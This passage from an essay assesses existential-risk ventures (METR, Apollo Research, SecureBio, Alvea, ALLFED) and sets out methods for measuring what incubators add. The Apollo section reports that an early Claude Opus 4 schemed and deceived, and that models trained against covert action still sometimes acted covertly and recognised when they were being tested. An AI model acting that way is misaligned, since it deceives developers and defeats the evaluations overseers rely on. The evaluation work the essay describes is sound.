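Even without METR, OpenAI would probably have given somebody access after such a public attack, but it might have taken longer to find people with the right skills whom outsiders would believe.

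### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn and his co-founders announced Apollo Research in London in May 2023. They saw a gap in detecting deception, where a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. The organisation planned to study both how models behave in tests and what happens inside them (Apollo Research, 2023). The next month it received $1,535,480 in start-up funding (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*, 2023). It started in a co-working space in Whitechapel (Prospect, *Can we make AI safe?*) and aimed to make only two to four offers for its evaluations team in the first round of hiring.

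OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Apollo's evaluations. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists seven models, from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, whose system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with a new model) contain these evaluations.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes the clearest case in which a decision may have changed. Apollo tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic released a later version. But Anthropic had also noticed that the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions, and thought this explained much of what Apollo saw, so it would probably have changed the model anyway. Apollo's advice gave Anthropic a second reason to change the model, and gave the public a warning that Anthropic might have worded more gently.

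In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI also tried to reduce such behaviour by training models to reason about rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions became much rarer in tests but didn't disappear. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, so the results may not hold outside tests. OpenAI owned the models and did the training, so it could have run a similar study alone, but it would have been assessing its own work.

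As part of its change to a public benefit corporation, Apollo Research (2026) set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If AI developers become important customers for such products, Apollo will have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

Its agreement with OpenAI will be a good test of its influence. Six people are to work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. They will examine, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if a model did so. Thezvi reports that OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds such as security and will choose which employees the team talks to. The strongest evidence of influence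 would be OpenAI changing or delaying a model after a bad report.

### SecureBio

SecureBio is a research nonprofit co-founded in 2022 by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. Its pandemic detection programme began a year earlier in Esvelt's research group as the Nucleic Acid Observatory. The programme finished moving out of MIT in November 2024, and SecureBio later renamed it SecureBio Detection.

Most disease surveillance looks for known pathogens, so it could miss a new virus, especially one designed to spread unnoticed. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Towards reliable early warning for catastrophic pandemics* describes this gap. The programme reads all kinds of genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, and looks for sequences that are becoming more common or seem engineered.

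Detecting a new virus in a sample takes a lot of sequencing. Suppose one in every 100 million fragments comes from the virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments can expect to see ten from the virus, but a laboratory that reads 100 million can expect to see only one and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Open Philanthropy partly funded this work. It supported the programme in August 2023 and later added $3.43 million (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio Nucleic Acid Observatory*). By November 2025 the programme was sampling wastewater at 31 sites in 19 cities and collecting 300 to 800 nasal swabs a week in Boston (Nucleic Acid Observatory, 2025).

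SecureBio can test part of its system without waiting for a pandemic. Collaborators at the University of Missouri added three kinds of engineered viral particles to samples, and the detection software achieved 79–89% of optimal performance, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO updates January 2025* (2025). This is strong evidence that the software can recognise sequences from such particles, but the share of outbreaks the programme would catch also depends on where infected people are and how quickly results arrive.

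SecureBio's early-warning programme has a real user, having worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's scheme for detecting pathogens carried by travellers. There is no well-known case of health officials acting earlier because of a SecureBio warning, but an early-warning system may be worth having even if it goes years without one.

SecureBio has had more visible influence on AI companies. SecureBio's *Find out more* lists publications including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used SecureBio's tests to judge whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Both companies tightened their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models could give serious help. But each also relied on several other tests, so they might have made the same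 decisions without SecureBio's results.

The best argument against a large counterfactual impact in detection is that governments expanded wastewater monitoring during COVID-19, and the CDC already had its travellers' scheme. Esvelt's group might also have continued the work at MIT. The argument is weaker for engineered pathogens, because a health agency has many reasons to track influenza and far fewer to look for a pathogen that has never appeared.

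### Alvea

Grigory Khimulya, Kyle Fish, Ethan Alley and Cate Hall founded Alvea in late 2021, as the Omicron variant of COVID-19 spread. Khimulya and Fish already had a company that used AI to design antibodies, as Khimulya recalls in Statecraft's *How to Speedrun a New Drug Application*. They expected poorer countries to wait a long time for updated vaccines. Alvea (2022) promised a DNA vaccine that would be cheap and easy to store. Open Philanthropy invested $5 million in the company in May 2022 and $1.25 million that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alvea* (2022).

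Alvea took its vaccine from design to a first clinical trial in less than six months, and its founders believe no startup had ever done this faster with a new drug. The company ran as many steps as possible in parallel and put everyone on whichever step was holding up the rest. The first manufacturers it asked wanted two years to make the vaccine's main ingredient, but Alvea got it in just over two months by redesigning the process with a supplier. Khimulya says the trial application took 48 hours to write, compared with the usual four months, although the four-month figure came only from his conversations with experts.

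The trial was in South Africa and Khimulya dealt mostly with regulators there, so it is better evidence about manufacturing and paperwork than about American approval. Statecraft nevertheless presents it as proof that companies can get through the American approval process much faster.

Alvea's vaccine didn't appear to give enough protection to justify more investment. The licensed Janssen vaccine used for comparison also did poorly. Most participants already had some immunity, which may have made any benefit harder to detect. Alvea then spent months on a second, inhaled vaccine that relied on less proven technology, but the team couldn't speed up early-stage research the way it could speed up paperwork.

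Alvea said in its 2023 closing statement that its prospects no longer justified the money, time and energy the company would need. Philanthropic and venture funding had both fallen sharply in late 2022. Alvea had tried to build a business speeding up other companies' drug development, pitching to more than 50 companies and completing two pilot projects. The executives disagreed about how promising this business was, but they all agreed to close the company.

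They also described mistakes, though they did not give these as the reason for closing. The company grew to about 35 people within months and was slow to cut spending after the first trial began. Its unusual ownership structure made it harder to raise money. Because Alvea had started as a short emergency project, it began planning for the longer term only after the emergency work was done.

A former Pfizer employee who works in biologics manufacturing thought Alvea should have listened more to people with industry experience. Pfizer had already announced an Omicron vaccine when Alvea started, and DNA vaccines of this type had a record of weak results. An Alvea team member replied that they had known both facts. They hoped a DNA booster might be good enough for countries that couldn't get or store the Pfizer vaccine, and nobody had yet tested one against a new variant. The attempt was reasonable,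 but the critic was right that it was unlikely to succeed.

Alvea returned its remaining funds to investors and tried to pass its more promising technologies on to other companies. The team published the trial data. Alvea also helped start Panoplia Laboratories, a nonprofit led by its former head of research and development, which took on many of Alvea's scientists. Alvea did not bring a vaccine into general use, and updated vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna arrived in September 2022 without its help.

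### ALLFED

The engineer David Denkenberger founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) in 2017. In 2014, he and Joshua Pearce had published *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a book about surviving a disaster that darkens the sky and destroys most of the world's crops. The world's food stocks would run out within months, and the darkness could last for years. ALLFED began with volunteers and individual donors, and later received much of its money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

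Its main output is research on foods that need little or no sunlight, or that could grow in a colder climate. It has studied sugar made from wood, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and moving hardy crops towards the equator. In 2024 Florian Jehn, Denkenberger and colleagues modelled seaweed farming after a nuclear war. They estimated that within 9 to 14 months, farms in tropical seas could grow the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand, although people couldn't eat that much seaweed and some would have to be used as animal feed or fuel.

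On the available evidence, ALLFED's work has informed planning but not spending decisions. Researchers in Argentina drew on it for a 2023 plan to protect the country's food supply if sunlight fell abruptly. There is little sign that any government has paid for a pilot factory or an emergency seaweed programme because of ALLFED.

Denkenberger was publishing on the subject before ALLFED existed, and university scientists also study nuclear winter and its effect on harvests. Some of the papers would therefore exist without it. But few other groups study how to feed people after harvests fail, so ALLFED's counterfactual contribution to the research is probably larger than another AI evaluator's would be.

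### How the cases compare

| Venture | Best-known users | Decision it may have changed | What people can test directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Four large AI developers, UK AI Security Institute | Company safety policies, outside access at OpenAI | Whether agents repeat the behaviour |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, Anthropic | Changes to Claude Opus 4 before release | Whether models repeat the behaviour |
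| SecureBio | CDC travellers' scheme, AI developers | Safeguards on AI models | Detection of added viruses |
| Alvea | None for the vaccine | None known | Speed, immune response |
| ALLFED | Researchers in Argentina | None known | Yields, cost and safety of foods |

The effects of the most influential ventures are the hardest to test. A biologist can add a virus to sewage and see whether SecureBio finds it, and a farmer can test whether seaweed grows in cold, dim water. Alvea's trial gave a fairly clear answer within months. No similar experiment shows whether METR's work has made a catastrophe less likely, because the value of that work depends on what developers do with the findings.

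It is at least possible to find out how developers respond to evaluators' findings. Developers could state in their system cards what they had planned to do before an evaluator reported and what they changed afterwards. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up. This is a good example for other evaluators, although it covers how OpenAI ran its tests, not whether it should have released the model.

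The other way evaluators can have influence is through government agencies. Founders Pledge argues that agencies in Britain, the United States and the European Union need outside expertise to do their basic work, but that evaluation capacity is worthless if the institutions that use it are dismantled. So the later value of an evaluator's work depends partly on elections it can't influence.

### Survivorship bias and missing counts

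Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted, because the others are no longer visible. METR, for example, publishes regularly, appears in newspapers and has money to hire, while a group that ran out of funds after eight months may leave only an abandoned website.

Suppose 100 ventures start and half of them close. If people write about 80% of the survivors but only 20% of the closures, a reader will find 40 survivors and 10 closures, and conclude that four in five ventures last when only half do.

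The bias also affects the lessons people draw. Khimulya remembers hiring the first 20 or 30 people in about two weeks. Because the vaccine didn't work, the hiring looks like the start of a spending problem, but it might now be a famous example of boldness if the vaccine had worked. Nobody can tell whether fast hiring helps without knowing how many successful and failed ventures did it.

Alvea is unusual because several people who worked there explained publicly what went wrong. One reader of its closing statement responded that talking about failed projects is really important. Founders have little reason to do so, since they may be looking for a job or another grant, and an honest account can embarrass colleagues and funders.

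Nobody appears to have published a count of how many organisations founded since about 2015 to reduce existential risk are still operating. Four of the five ventures described here are still operating, but that rate can't be generalised to the field, because these are ventures that people still talk about.

A count would need rules for ambiguous cases. ARC Evals and the Nucleic Acid Observatory no longer exist under those names, but their work continues. Panoplia Laboratories could count as a new venture or as the surviving part of Alvea. Some organisations keep a website and a bank account long after most of their work has stopped.

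The most practical method would be to take every venture that received a first grant from a large funder in a particular year and find out what happened to each. A researcher could start with Open Philanthropy's public records, which include the start-up grant to Apollo and the investments in Alvea. The results would still make the field as a whole look more successful than it is, because they would leave out founders who never persuaded anyone to fund their first year.

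## How could one tell what an incubator added?

A founder who goes through an incubator and then starts a successful venture might have started it anyway. The incubator's staff can claim that without them the venture would never have existed, would have started later, or would have been weaker, and these claims imply very different amounts of impact. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without the training programme MATS. Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus thinks something like his group's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

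### Never, later or weaker

Suppose a venture starts in January 2027 with an incubator's help and works on a problem that will stop mattering at the end of 2031. The next table shows what the incubator added, depending on what the founders would have done alone.

| Without the incubator | Work done by the end of 2031 | Added by the incubator |
|---|---|---|
| The venture never starts | None | 60 months |
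| It starts 11 months later | 49 months | 11 months |
| It starts on time but gets a fifth less done | Equivalent of 48 months | 12 months |

The 11-month head start is worth less than a fifth as much as a venture that would not otherwise exist. This slightly understates the incubator's contribution, because organisations usually get more done as they grow, and the delayed venture loses the months when it would have been most experienced. If monthly output rises steadily from zero, the head start is worth a third of the venture's total work. But if the delayed venture would also have closed 11 months later, the incubator only made the same work happen earlier.

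The value of a head start can depend heavily on timing. If a regulator settles its rules for testing AI models in October 2027, the venture with the head start has nine months to influence them, while the one that starts in December is too late. People who expect AI to transform the world soon also have reason to value speed, because if the work will matter for only two years, 11 months is nearly half of that time. For a venture that prepares for volcanic winters, by contrast, the delay matters only if an eruption comes early enough for the extra 11 months of preparation to make a difference.

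Nobody knows for certain which row of the table applies. If there is a 10% chance that the venture would never have started, a 60% chance of the delay and a 30% chance of the weaker version, the incubator added about 16 months on average (6 + 6.6 + 3.6). More than a third of that comes from the 10% chance, which is the hardest of the three probabilities to estimate.

### What programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited how 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and Constellation's Astra Fellowship, measure their impact. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. The specialist estimated total spending on such programmes at $70 million or more. These programmes mostly train researchers, not founders, so the findings apply to incubators only indirectly.

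| What the auditor looked for | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Measures of success fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind the main claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

Programmes with more money seemed to share less detail. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or giving the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it, including the least favourable estimate. Ryan Kidd of MATS thought AI Safety Camp needed an independent report because it had struggled to raise money, whereas better-funded programmes had little reason to pay for one.

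Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has carried out several very detailed investigations of MATS but has never published them. That should make a donor somewhat less worried that nobody has evaluated the programme, but other programmes can't learn from a private report, and outsiders can't find its mistakes. A funder also usually wants to know which of its options is best, and it can decide that without working out what would have happened to the participants otherwise. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of the funder's own team, supports this kind of spending with first-principles arguments, survey results and many conversations with people in the field, but without a comparison group.

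Kidd would like AI safety to have an evaluator like GiveWell, and said he would fund it himself if he had no conflict of interest. He doubts that a general expert in data and evaluation could run it, because they would also have to judge which research matters, and AI safety grantmakers are already struggling to hire people who can. He is probably right about judging research, but finding out whether rejected applicants now work in the field or have founded an organisation takes much less expertise.

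His other argument was about speed. MATS's most important results, such as new research organisations, appear 6 to 18 months after a cohort ends, and he thinks the world may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities. Another commenter said that since programmes obviously work, they should pick a short-term measure and start improving it. Kidd's point is a good argument against disrupting a cohort but a weak one against looking up what past applicants did, because that needs no change to any cohort.

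At least one programme outside the 17, the AI safety course provider ML4Good, responded quickly by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group. ML4Good said it would aim to include one with its next cohort.

### Asking the people who took part

Most programmes that discuss their counterfactual impact ask participants about it, as Catalyze has done. MATS, one of the more open programmes, got responses from 46% of the former participants in its older survey, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

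The 78% is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who sees only a 10% chance that MATS was essential could honestly answer "possibly". It also leaves out people who didn't answer. If 46% of those asked answered this question, the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone else would have said no, to 90%, if everyone else would have said yes. Neither extreme is likely, but people whose careers went well are probably more willing to fill in a form from the programme that trained them.

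The survey also found that 30% of former participants would have joined without any stipend. The auditor took this as a warning sign because people that motivated would probably have entered AI safety anyway. On this view, MATS may be reporting the effect of its selection as the effect of its training. But people may also be willing to work unpaid because they expect to gain a lot from a programme. The 30% figure shows that the stipend was not what brought these people in, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the mentors helped them.

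A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that respondents are likely to be more engaged and successful than those who didn't answer, and that their views of its effect on them are subjective. Respondents named better research or technical skill as a benefit 32 times, and a stronger CV, professional connections or a mentor's reference 75 times in total. This matters for estimating impact because a skilled researcher can do work that would otherwise not happen, while a better CV may only help one candidate get a job that another would have done equally well.

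Hobbhahn's statement about Apollo is stronger evidence than an anonymous checkbox answer because he knows what he was planning at the time and made a specific claim in public. Still, he can't know what would have happened if he had never joined MATS, and founders who feel grateful to a programme may underrate their own persistence. MATS also had a reason to publish the most favourable statements it received. A record of what founders intended before they entered a programme would help. An incubator can ask every applicant what they will do if it rejects them, then check whether the rejected applicants did it.

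### Displacement

A founder may be right that a venture would not exist without an incubator but still overstate what the world gained by ignoring what economists call displacement. The founder may have left another useful project, and the venture's first grant may have used money that would have gone to somebody else.

If a funder supports an incubator's graduate instead of the next project on its list, and that project would have achieved 80% as much with the same money, the world gains only a fifth of what the graduate's venture achieves. If the incubator attracts a donor who would otherwise have spent the money on luxuries, no other project loses funding, so there is no such loss to subtract.

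The auditor made the same point about jobs. A placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have taken the post. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second condition. 80,000 Hours came closest, by reporting 15 cases in which its headhunting led an employer to hire someone it had not otherwise been considering. Programmes could learn more by asking employers, when they hire, who would have got the job if this person had not applied. An incubator could ask funders what they would otherwise have done with the money.

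An incubator's selection may also help funders who have little time to assess people they don't know. One commenter on the audit noted that employers save effort when a programme has already assessed a candidate, so some of the selection could itself be a service. Kidd's critics can accept this, since such a service would still justify a shorter and cheaper programme than one said to transform its participants.

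### Near-miss comparison

Comparing an incubator's founders with the average applicant would flatter the incubator, because it picked the people it thought most likely to succeed. A near-miss comparison reduces this problem by comparing people it just accepted with people it just rejected. The steps are simple:

1. Staff score every applicant before making any offers, and keep the scores.
2. They publish the outcomes they will measure and the date on which they will measure them, for example whether the applicant is running a funded organisation after two years.
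3. They pick out the last few applicants above the line and the first few below it.
4. Someone who doesn't know who got in collects the same information about both groups, from public records where possible.
5. The difference between the groups is a rough estimate of what the programme added.

The method works only if small differences in score mean very little. That is plausible in AI safety, given how much one senior researcher's impressions of junior colleagues changed over time.

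An evaluator should compare an incubator's results per applicant, not per venture, because many rejected applicants will never found anything. Suppose that 40 accepted applicants start 20 ventures, of which 10 are operating two years later, while 40 narrowly rejected applicants start 8, of which 6 are still operating. Half of the incubator's ventures survived, compared with three-quarters of the others, so the incubator looks harmful. But the others had a higher survival rate because only the most determined of the rejected applicants went ahead alone. Counted per applicant, the incubator's group did better, with 10 surviving ventures from 40 people compared with 6 from 40.

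Displacement can also make a near-miss comparison misleading. Suppose an incubator accepts its 40 strongest applicants and rejects the next 40, and funders have money for 24 ventures. Without the incubator, they would back 12 applicants from each group. Because they trust its choices, they instead back 16 of those it accepts and 8 of those it rejects. A near-miss comparison would show success rates of 40% and 20%, which would suggest that the incubator had doubled a founder's chances. But funders would still back 24 ventures, and the incubator would only have changed who runs them.

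### Regression discontinuity

Applicants just above the line still have slightly higher scores than those just below it, and a simple comparison counts that as part of the programme's effect. A regression discontinuity design corrects for this by using the scores of people further from the line. The evaluator plots success against score, fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the accepted ones, and measures the jump between the two lines at the cut-off:

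outcome = *a* + *τD* + *b*(*x* − *c*) + *dD*(*x* − *c*)

Here *x* is the applicant's score, *c* is the cut-off, and *D* is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The slope below the cut-off is *b*, and *d* allows a different slope above it. The programme's effect at the cut-off is *τ*.

For example, suppose an incubator accepts every applicant who scores 70 or more. Rejected applicants who scored about 65 succeed 20% of the time, and accepted applicants who scored about 75 succeed 45% of the time, a gap of 25 percentage points. In both groups, the chance of success rises by one percentage point with each extra point of score, so applicants who score 70 would succeed 25% of the time without the programme and 40% of the time with it. The programme's effect is therefore 15 percentage points, and the other 10 come from the difference in scores.

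The design fails if staff quietly move their favourites over the cut-off, or if something else changes at that point. If half of the near-misses join a similar incubator, the comparison measures the advantage of one incubator over another rather than over no help. Scores can also hide disagreements between scorers. A commenter who hires technical staff recalled a round in which panel members had all used the same labels but turned out to have different ideas of a strong candidate.

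Some programmes don't have a single admissions cutoff to study. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and MATS used a language model to grade them against written criteria. On the track for experimental research, research skills made up half of the total score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Roughly the top 600 could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers. Applicants who just made the top 600 had only a small chance of a place, so comparing them with those who just missed it would greatly dilute any effect of the programme.

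A better comparison would pair the last person each mentor accepted with the first one that mentor turned down. With about 100 mentors, one cohort might supply close to 100 pairs, although some of the people turned down would get in through another mentor.

Both methods measure the effect on people near the cut-off. That helps a funder decide whether an incubator should take 12 founders instead of 10, but it is less useful for deciding whether the incubator should exist. Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good said that its courses exist mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Neither method can measure the effect on those three, because no rejected applicant is comparable with them.

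The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme's effect may be largest for applicants near the admission cutoff. Either could be right about founders. A brilliant scientist who has never managed anyone might gain a great deal from an incubator, while another with wealthy friends and an experienced co-founder might gain nothing.

### How many ventures it takes

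A comparison can be fair and still be too small to show anything. Suppose that 20% of ventures succeed without an incubator and 40% succeed with it. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and a 5% chance of seeing an effect where there is none. If the two success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of ventures needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

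With rates of 20% and 40%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80 ventures in each group.

| Success without the incubator | Success with it | Ventures needed in each group | Cohorts of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20 | about 2 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | more than 7 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 | about 26 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | about 39 |

An incubator that runs one cohort of 11 a year would need more than seven years of cohorts, plus the wait for the last cohort's results, to show that it had doubled its founders' chances of success. With a single cohort, the chance of detecting such an effect is less than one in five. The last row is the most discouraging because impact in this field is probably heavy-tailed, so the few outstanding ventures matter most. Doubling the share of outstanding ventures from 5% to 10% would be an extremely good result, but confirming it would take longer than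 a working lifetime.

These figures are for groups that differ only by chance. Regression discontinuity usually needs more people, because the evaluator has to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of the score. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, it needs about 2.75 times as many, or around 220 in each group instead of 80.

A small study can still be worth doing, as long as nobody reads "no significant effect" as "no effect". A result that raises a funder's confidence from 50% to 65% may be enough to decide a grant. A small study could also rule out very large effects. If 11 narrowly rejected applicants do about as well as 11 accepted founders, the incubator can hardly be raising founders' chance of success from zero to nearly 100%.

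### Pooling, consent and lotteries

The obvious way to get more cases is to pool data from several programmes. Four incubators that each start ten ventures a year would reach 80 in two years. They would have to agree on what counts as success, and each incubator would have to record how far its applicants were from its cut-off. A precedent in ordinary business is the Global Accelerator Learning Initiative, which spent five years collecting data on accelerators around the world and their applicants, and summarised the findings in *Does Acceleration Work?* (2021).

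Pooling results across incubators gives an average effect, which can hide large differences between them. If one incubator raises its founders' success rate by 20 percentage points and another lowers it by 20, the pooled effect is zero. A funder who relied on that result would close the good programme along with the bad one.

Studying applicants' careers also raises a question about their rights, because they gave their details only so that a programme could decide whether to accept them. The auditor thinks programmes need either new consent from past applicants or a documented assessment that the programme has a legitimate interest in using the data. Programmes should also remove names before the analysis and never report on an individual. For future rounds, a consent tick-box on the application form would be enough.

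A programme that studies its own past data could look at the results and publish them only if they are favourable. Registering the study plan publicly beforehand makes this harder, as does giving the data to an outsider before anyone has looked up what happened to the applicants.

The strongest design is a lottery. An incubator can accept the applicants it is sure about, reject the clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the near-equals in between. If staff can't tell these people apart, the programme loses almost nothing by drawing lots, and the lottery removes the difference in scores that regression discontinuity has to correct. But it produces few cases. An incubator that each year fills five places on merit and draws six more founders from a pool of 12 would take over 13 years to reach 80 in each group on its own.

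Kidd was unenthusiastic about randomising admissions at MATS. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he thinks even slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Others worried that it would be unfair to lose a place by chance at an important point in a career. Somebody suggested that programmes could announce the rules in advance and give those who lost the draw a certificate saying that they had qualified. Most incubators don't depend on volunteer mentors to accept each founder, so Kidd's main objection applies less to them. The fairness concern applies more widely, but if a programme's rankings are mostly noise near the cut-off, chance already largely decides who gets those places.

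### What trials of business programmes found

Researchers have used all three designs to study programmes for ordinary companies. *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) applied regression discontinuity to Start-Up Chile, a government accelerator. According to an earlier draft, *Business Accelerators* (2014), the programme gave each venture $40,000, a work visa and free office space, and took no shares in return. Every four months it accepted the 100 applicants whom outside judges had ranked highest, so there was a clear cutoff between the 100th and the 101st. Some participants also got into a further scheme that gave them access to leading mentors.

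Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found that schooling, combined with money and space, significantly improved ventures' performance. They found no evidence that money and space alone helped, at least for ventures near the cut-off.

A much larger experiment in Nigeria gives almost the opposite impression. YouWiN!, the competition whose judges could not predict which firms would do best, awarded 480 of its 1,200 grants to the highest-rated plans. It then dropped the weakest remaining semi-finalists and drew lots among the other 1,841. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, followed the 729 who won the draw and the 1,112 who lost. Both groups had already taken a four-day course on writing a business plan, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of a grant of about $50,000.

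Three years after applying, winners who had wanted to start a firm were 37 percentage points more likely than losers to be running one. They were also 23 points more likely to have a firm with ten or more workers, which 11% of the losers had. Among people who already had a firm, winning raised the firm's chance of survival by 20 points. The effects were smaller but still present in 2016, during an economic crisis and more than three years after the last payments. A later project, *Long-term impacts of winning a Business Plan Competition*, aimed to track the same firms for longer.

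McKenzie found that winners bought more equipment and hired more people, but had no more mentors, contacts or self-belief than the losers. A lack of capital seems to have held the entrants back. Fewer than one in ten of the existing firms had ever had a formal loan, and many of the businesses were poultry farms, fish farms or small workshops that could put $50,000 to use at once. The Chilean ventures may have had other ways to raise money but more to learn. A founder who wants to reduce existential risk could be in either position, since the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project got different answers from its survey and its interviews about whether money was the obstacle.

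The Nigerian study also had good follow-up, with its third survey reaching 87% of the winners and 80.5% of the losers. McKenzie then assumed that every missing winner had closed their firm and every missing loser was still in business, and still found that winning made people more likely to be running a firm. A result based on a survey with a 46% response rate would be very unlikely to hold under the same assumption.

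The best evidence on accelerators in the United States comes from comparing ventures they accepted with ventures they almost accepted. *Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) used private data on both groups from leading accelerators. In three of the four cohorts studied, participants raised 47% to 171% more money over the next two to three years than ventures that were almost accepted. Participants also had more web traffic and hired more staff. But some accelerators had no effect, and some made certain outcomes worse, even though all of them were well regarded.

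The accelerators' final choices involved interviews of only 10 to 30 minutes, so staff had little time to discover hidden differences between ventures. This makes it more believable that the near-misses were as good as the participants. But most of the programmes chose ventures by overall impression and gave no scores, so a regression discontinuity would not have been possible.

Hallen and colleagues also interviewed participants, directors and mentors at eight accelerators. They concluded that founders gained mainly by consulting many different people intensively over a short period, which stopped them from pursuing poor ideas. Experienced founders benefited too. Part of the effect came from founders who gave up other jobs, and part may reflect good ventures and good accelerators choosing each other.

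### What carries over when profit is not the aim

The results of these studies are encouraging for incubators, but the effect sizes should not be applied to existential risk, because the studies measured money raised, web traffic, sales and jobs. A venture that reduces existential risk may need only six staff, and a harmful one does more damage if it grows faster.

Money raised is an especially poor measure in this field because a few funders supply most of the grants, so one venture's grant may come at another's expense. Nigerian firms may also have taken some customers from their competitors, but a wider economy can grow, unlike one funder's budget for the year.

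The benefit of consulting many people may only partly carry over to organisations working on existential risk. Customers can quickly tell a software founder whether a product is useful. Twenty advisers who have read the same essays about AI could persuade a founder to abandon an unusual idea that was right. The American accelerators also drew on entrepreneurs and investors who had already seen many companies succeed or fail, and nobody has comparable experience of preventing extinction.

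Yu, Cohen and Hallen, in *Do Accelerators Influence Entrepreneurs' Future Careers?*, note that top accelerators lead founders to shut down unpromising startups sooner, and this effect probably carries over to nonprofit incubators. Earlier closure could be more valuable for nonprofits, because donors can fund them for years without evidence that they help anyone. But an evaluator who measures only survival might underrate the best incubators. If an incubator persuades four out of ten founders to give up bad ideas within six months, and those founders then do better work elsewhere, its survival rate will look poor. The evaluator would have to look at what the founders did next. Yu and colleagues study this for ordinary accelerators, because earlier research had left it unclear whether accelerators influence founders' careers beyond the current startup.

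A study of existential risk incubators would therefore need to follow people as well as organisations, and to judge the quality of what they produce. Kidd suggested that a panel of experts could assess the research MATS fellows have done by the end of the programme. For an incubator, experts could read work by founders it accepted and applicants it narrowly rejected, two years after the decision and without knowing who had been accepted, and say which work they would have wanted to exist. The experts might still misjudge what reduces risk, but their mistakes would be less likely to favour the incubator.

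## What did the first incubators achieve?

Organisers of existential risk programmes often treat Charity Entrepreneurship as the model. It has launched over 50 charities since 2018, mostly in global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with AIM's chief executive Samantha Kagel, reports that roughly 85% of participants receive funding for their first year, and that the charities together reach 75 million people and a billion animals.

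The number of people a charity reaches is a weak measure of its impact. When Charity Entrepreneurship used this measure in 2023, a reader who works in Uganda replied that $10,000 would be enough to put any message in front of a million people there. Charity Entrepreneurship largely agreed, and said many of its charities would need a randomised trial before anyone could really know their impact.

### The incubator's own grades

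In March 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) graded the 23 charities it had started in four years:

- 40% were at least as cost-effective as the strongest charities in their field, such as those that GiveWell recommends.
- 40% were in a steady state, which meant that they did less good or that their results were less clear. Every charity began in this group for its first year.
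- 20% had closed or might close.

That makes about nine, nine and five charities. The progress figures behind the grades came from the charities' own updates in January 2023. Several of the most impressive figures were estimates of what a charity could achieve if it grew much larger.

One commenter called the success rates "implausibly good". The commenter argued that most of the charities were small and young, and that a lot of charitable work achieves nothing or does harm, so some of the "steady" group probably belonged with those that might close. The article also advertised for applicants. Another commenter would have expected a success rate closer to 5% than 40%.

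Joey Savoie, who then ran the incubator, replied that success means something different for a charity. He would count a charity as a success if it spent $1 million a year and was twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's best, whereas a startup investor would consider an organisation of that size too small to matter. He thought perhaps one charity in 25 had a significant chance of success by an investor's standard of size. This makes the 40% less surprising, but it doesn't show that the grades were right.

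A commenter raised a more serious objection, that the grading could be circular. The incubator chooses an idea because its researchers think it is cost-effective, and may then rely on the same research to judge the charity. Savoie's answer was to trust outside evaluators. The commenter pointed out that outsiders probably draw on the same studies.

The Maternal Health Initiative, a Charity Entrepreneurship charity that has since closed, is an example of this problem. Kagel says that a large body of evidence supported its work with women after childbirth, but that the studies had measured the wrong outcomes. This became clear only when the charity collected its own data. An evaluator who had read the earlier studies would probably have approved the idea too.

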